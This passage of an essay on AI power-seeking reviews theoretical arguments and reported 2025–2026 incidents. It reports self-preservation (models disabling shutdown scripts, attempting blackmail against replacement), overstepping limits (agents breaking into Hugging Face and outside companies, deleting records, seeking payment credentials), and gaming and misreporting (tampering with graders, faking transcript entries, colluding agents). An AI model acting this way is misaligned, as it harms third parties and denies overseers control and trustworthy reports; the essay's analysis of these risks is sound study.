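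Such cases are rare, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the rest at 1/12. The table gives the expected utility for two kinds of agent.

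| What the agent wants | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except one bad outcome | 1 | 11/12 |
| Only one good outcome | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Agents that are easy to please prefer the first position, and agents that are hard to please prefer the second. Predicting which position agents in general will seek therefore requires knowing which kind is more common.

The difficulty largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney concludes that such a chance would tempt most agents of the kind in the model, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power meant giving up a great deal. The result is much less predictive in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. As in Carlsmith's framework,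 the strength of the argument depends on how much power the AI could gain.

Tarsney's agents also differ from real systems because nobody has shaped their goals. Training might give AI values that make it averse to seeking power, and Tarsney doesn't argue that it won't. Also, one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to any of the others, each has absolute power over the toppings.

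### How far misalignment would have to go

Thorstad (2026) considers two ways of arguing that AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and finds both inadequate. He had made part of this case in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which Tarsney was partly responding to.

One argument holds that because it is difficult to give AI the right goals, people will deploy misaligned systems, and that these systems will seek catastrophic amounts of power. Thorstad objects that even an AI that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned. To be willing to disempower humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about that harm, or care so much about something else that the harm no longer mattered. The known failures are much smaller. An agent rewarded when it saw no dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head, and another, trained to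 open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

Thorstad argues that language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible that gives everyone tumors to test treatments. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would give people tumors, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The test shows that the model can recognize the problem, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do as an agent, for the same reason that Crawford discounted models' stated wishes for money and survival. Defenders of the classic argument expect a very capable AI to understand human wishes perfectly well, but worry that it won't share them.

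Thorstad also criticizes the theorem by Turner and colleagues, because its count of reward functions depends on how a modeler divides up the possibilities. In the example with ten final states, one of them shutdown, a modeler could replace shutdown with 91 harmless states, in each of which the machine counts a different flock of sheep. The highest reward would then fall on a harmless state 91 times in 100, so by the same reasoning most agents would retire to count sheep. Thorstad calls a more elaborate version of this retreat Dreamland. If it works, it offers an easy fix for power-seeking. If instead a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as equivalent to shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents would do.

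An agent also doesn't act on rewards it might have had. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and is strongly averse to robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming one. His upbringing made the swap unlikely, and he expects even imperfect training to do something similar for an AI. The objection shows that a claim about "most reward functions" doesn't imply the same claim about "most AIs". It doesn't establish how reliable training will be, and the people he criticizes are much more pessimistic about that than he is.

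### Amodei on the single goal

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei takes the dangers of AI seriously, but thinks that people who consider disaster inevitable have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof. They assume, he writes, that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers had found that models are far more complex and pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from human writing.

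Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a strawman. A commenter under *On the adolescence of technology*, a review of his essay, rejected that charge. Amodei's description fits the button presser and the paperclip maker, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares's version less well, because theirs allows for a great many preferences. Having several motives makes an AI safer only if some of them restrain the others.

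One critic on LessWrong replied that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, visible in markets, biology and computer security, and doesn't depend on the psychology of any particular model. On this view, current systems show little power-seeking because they aren't yet very powerful. If a company built a capable AI without this tendency, somebody else could build a stronger one that had it, with less effort. Mowshowitz had made a similar point about competition in 2023.

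Another commenter defended Amodei with the example of a programming agent. Such an agent might see that ruling the world would raise the chance of finishing its software and still write the code, because training had shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the code exists. People often agree that an argument is sound and then don't act on it. The commenter thought language models mostly worked this way and might continue to as they improved, but wouldn't have risked building a general intelligence on that argument alone. The critic answered that reasoning from outcomes back to actions is so effective, especially under fierce competition, that the behavior of present models is a poor guide to what more powerful ones will do.

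## AI agents' behavior since the essay, and where progress writers stand

In March 2026, Crawford described an AI agent as a program that gives a language model a goal and a few tools, then runs it in a loop. The model plans, acts, checks the result and tries again until it succeeds. In 2023, when Crawford reviewed the evidence, early agents such as AutoGPT, from March of that year, couldn't stay coherent long enough to accomplish anything of note. Agents can now write whole programs, so researchers can watch what they do when something stands between them and a goal.

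### Switching off a model in the middle of a task

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested whether models would resist shutdown. A model worked through simple math problems and learned partway that the computer would shut down before it finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script even when instructed not to interfere with it, up to 97% of the time in some setups.

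This looks like the coffee robot, since the models had problems left to solve and couldn't solve them once the computer was off. But they also had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had merely guessed wrong about which came first. When they rewrote the prompt to say that allowing shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade also found that resistance depended heavily on the instruction's wording and position. A machine that obeys a clear order is much less worrying than the one in the classic argument, which resists because the order threatens its goal.

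Anthropic published a harsher test of 16 leading models from several companies in June 2025. In the best-known scenario, a model handling a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The law professor Peter Salib reports that essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage or murder to avoid replacement or shutdown.

Anthropic designed these scenarios to give the models almost no harmless options, so the results don't indicate how often a model would behave this way in actual use. Play-acting doesn't fully explain the results, because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it believed the scenario was real. It did so in about 55% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it concluded it was in a test.

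### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Some exercises were mistakenly impossible because nobody could break in through the specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

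The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and relied heavily on AI to read them. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

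Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent the following days trying to get past one by building easier versions of the target software, altering the records of their own actions and looking for ways to tamper with the grading.

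The agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. Ryan Greenblatt's summary (2026) lists some less common motives, such as finding answers to particular exercises and getting credentials or computing infrastructure for the group to share. The agents took login credentials and data, and became able to run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers. They also got administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. METR found no sign that any of this got them past the scorer.

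The case resembles Bostrom's AI that makes 32 paperclips and then keeps gathering resources to check them. The agents had a bounded goal and already held the right answer, but they kept acquiring more access because they doubted it would count. They thought the scorer would probably reject the flag, though, whereas Bostrom's AI spends resources to remove the last fraction of a percent of doubt. Crawford had expected only extreme optimization pressure to turn a harmless goal into a dangerous one. Here, a test that seemed impossible to pass honestly was enough, at least for a model that OpenAI called "highly persistent".

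Some of the behavior fits the classic argument less well. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises but would give the others useful information. An agent that cares only about its own goal has no reason to do that. The agents recruiting volunteers did look for ones with little to lose, such as those that had nearly used up their budgets. Still, many agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their "peers", even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their assignment. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part.

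About 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, in which an agent appears to run one command while running another. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests of this technique. The agents developed it to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt writes that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The faked entries could still mislead a person relying on the transcripts.

### Claude on the open internet

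In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases of its Claude models breaking into outside systems. These also happened during exercises in finding a hidden flag. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
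- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realized that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Mythos 5 behaved most like the baker in Crawford's title. It needed an account to publish its software, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. The phone number cost money. Although the model was looking for only one piece of data, it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency. When that failed, it used a free email service. It sought money only for this small step, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four cases. Anthropic also found no attempt to hide evidence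 or work with other agents.

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic leaned towards the explanation that the models thought they were in a simulation, as the prompts implied, and that nobody had told them which systems were off limits. Later experiments changed its view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real hardly changed what the model did, though it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown individual pieces of the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognize a real system.

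Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Unclear instructions explain more of what Opus 4.7 did. It correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

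Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30% figure may therefore overstate how often they would harm real systems.

Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. These figures don't give a rate for agents in general use, because many of the transcripts came from settings where a break-in was impossible.

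### Cheating as the aim, access as the means

On one reading, the incidents are early cases of what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The systems had a limited goal, to retrieve one flag, and while pursuing it they acquired credentials, data and control of other people's computers without permission.

On the other reading, this is the reward hacking that Crawford expected. He predicted in the essay that sufficiently intelligent AI would game the system, skirt the rules and deceive others for advantage, and the OpenAI agents did all three to pass a test. Breaking into a computer also departs much less from an agent's instructions if it was told to hack than if it was sent to fetch coffee. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where users haven't asked for a cyberattack.

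Both readings can be true, which weakens the essay's contrast between plentiful evidence of reward hacking and almost none of power-seeking. At Hugging Face, the agents sought unauthorized access in order to cheat. Crawford's claim about the evidence is therefore out of date if power-seeking means taking more access than overseers allow. It still holds for AI takeover, since neither METR nor Anthropic describes an agent trying to take control from humans.

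The incidents also test Crawford's claim that a trained professional can use AI safely, because professionals at two of the leading AI companies ran these exercises. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is consistent with level 2 on Crawford's scale, where a technology is safe only in very careful hands. But Crawford expected a sensibly designed machine to have no reason to go to such lengths, and these machines needed external restrictions to stop them.

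Anthropic regards its incidents as more severe cases of recklessness and biased reasoning, two faults it had already seen in its models, and not as a new kind of misalignment. It agreed to an independent investigation of the incidents by METR, which was to last eight weeks at first. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. Anthropic also supports a coordinated, verifiable way of pacing AI development so that safety research can keep up with what the models can do.

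### Four ways to doubt doom

The apple pie essay was the last of four posts on AI safety that Crawford published in mid-2023, according to the archive of The Roots of Progress. The others included *Developing a technology with safety in mind* and a plea for "solutionism", which means admitting that a problem is real and setting out to solve it. On 21 July, in the Future of Life Institute's *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI* (2023), Crawford discussed safety as a part of progress and covered insurance, subsidies and bug bounties as ways to deal with AI risk. That March, the institute had organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Crawford shared its interest in safety but saw safety as a product of progress, like speed or comfort, and therefore a poor reason to stop.

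This put Crawford between two movements. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good, and many of them worry that AI could cause human extinction. Effective accelerationists, or "e/acc", want technology to advance as fast as possible. At the end of 2023, in *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, Crawford described how the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the fight over control of OpenAI had damaged effective altruism. Crawford liked the accelerationists' boldness but found little in their movement beyond memes, and thought that building an abundant future would require a philosophy.

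In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a written exchange with the magazine editor Clara Collier, Crawford traced part of the disagreement to how the two sides handle uncertainty. Effective altruists tend to put a probability on everything, including AI catastrophe, while people in the progress movement are more likely to say there are too many unknowns for any number to mean much. Crawford had similarly told James Babcock on the Progress Forum that AI safety was "a real issue" but that "hard takeoff" scenarios, in which an AI improves itself so fast that nobody can react, were extremely difficult to reason about.

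Collier replied that most arguments about AI risk are about how existing technology might perform over the next few years or decades, and don't depend on long chains of logic about the distant future. Refusing to give any probability would imply that nobody can tell whether a transformation is coming or centuries of business as usual lie ahead, and Collier didn't believe that. The objection has become stronger since, because by 2026 anyone could observe agents breaking rules to reach their goals.

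Tyler Cowen doubts prediction more than Crawford does. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the results of so large a change, and that people who reason their way to doom are attempting forecasts nobody could have made well in earlier technological revolutions. He also argued that people grow gloomier the longer they speculate, because destruction is easier to imagine than creation. Crawford's essay examines a particular mechanism and finds it unconvincing, so evidence about that mechanism can count against the essay. The 2026 incidents do little to weaken Cowen's argument, since a few break-ins don't make the long run predictable.

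Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists outside the progress movement, base their argument on how organizations adopt technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a system that takes commands too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This supports Crawford's expectation that companies will want machines with some sense of cost. But the trouble in 2026 came earlier, during tests of whether the systems were fit for use.

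The same difficulty affects the policies Crawford favors. In the exchange with Collier, Crawford supported thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, company policies that tie safeguards to capabilities, and stronger defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks. Crawford opposed licenses for chips or training runs, and any agency that would approve AI systems before release. All of the Anthropic incidents happened during model tests, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe. Testing remains useful, but tests now need the kind of containment used for dangerous experiments in other fields.

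### Crawford's later statements

Crawford's more recent writing is mostly about what AI can do for people. The newsletter's "Intelligence Age" series, which The Roots of Progress announced in June 2025, covers future applications of AI. A chapter of Crawford's book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* argues that AI can greatly expand human agency, and the chapter's summary on Freethink begins with the condition "If we get AI right".

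Crawford's clearest later statement on risk is in a digest of 20 February 2026, where he responded to *The Hot Mess of AI*. In that paper, Anthropic researchers suggest that powerful AI may fail incoherently, in ways that look more like industrial accidents than the classic scenario of an AI relentlessly pursuing a wrong goal. They recommend more work on reward hacking and less on the classic scenario. Their view was close to that of the apple pie essay, but Crawford doubted that it would hold up, because developers were rapidly making AI more coherent and a more coherent system is better able to optimize the wrong goal. He thought people had underrated the industrial accident, but didn't find the classic scenario "any less worrying than before".

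Two weeks later, Crawford published an account of six weeks spent building software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, including a to-do app and an arithmetic game for his daughter. He compared the agents to bright junior engineers who behave like cowboys, and trained them to write tests and to keep their experiments away from live data. In 2023, he had written that ChatGPT had no goals but that somebody would surely build systems with goals. The 2026 account describes such systems at length and with delight, and doesn't mention power-seeking.

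Crawford still takes AI risk seriously without treating it as a reason to stop, though his February comment gives more weight than the essay did to the danger of a coherent system with the wrong goal. He wrote both before the Hugging Face attack. None of the titles that The Roots of Progress published between July and September 2026 concerns AI risk, and there is no known response from Crawford to that summer's incidents.
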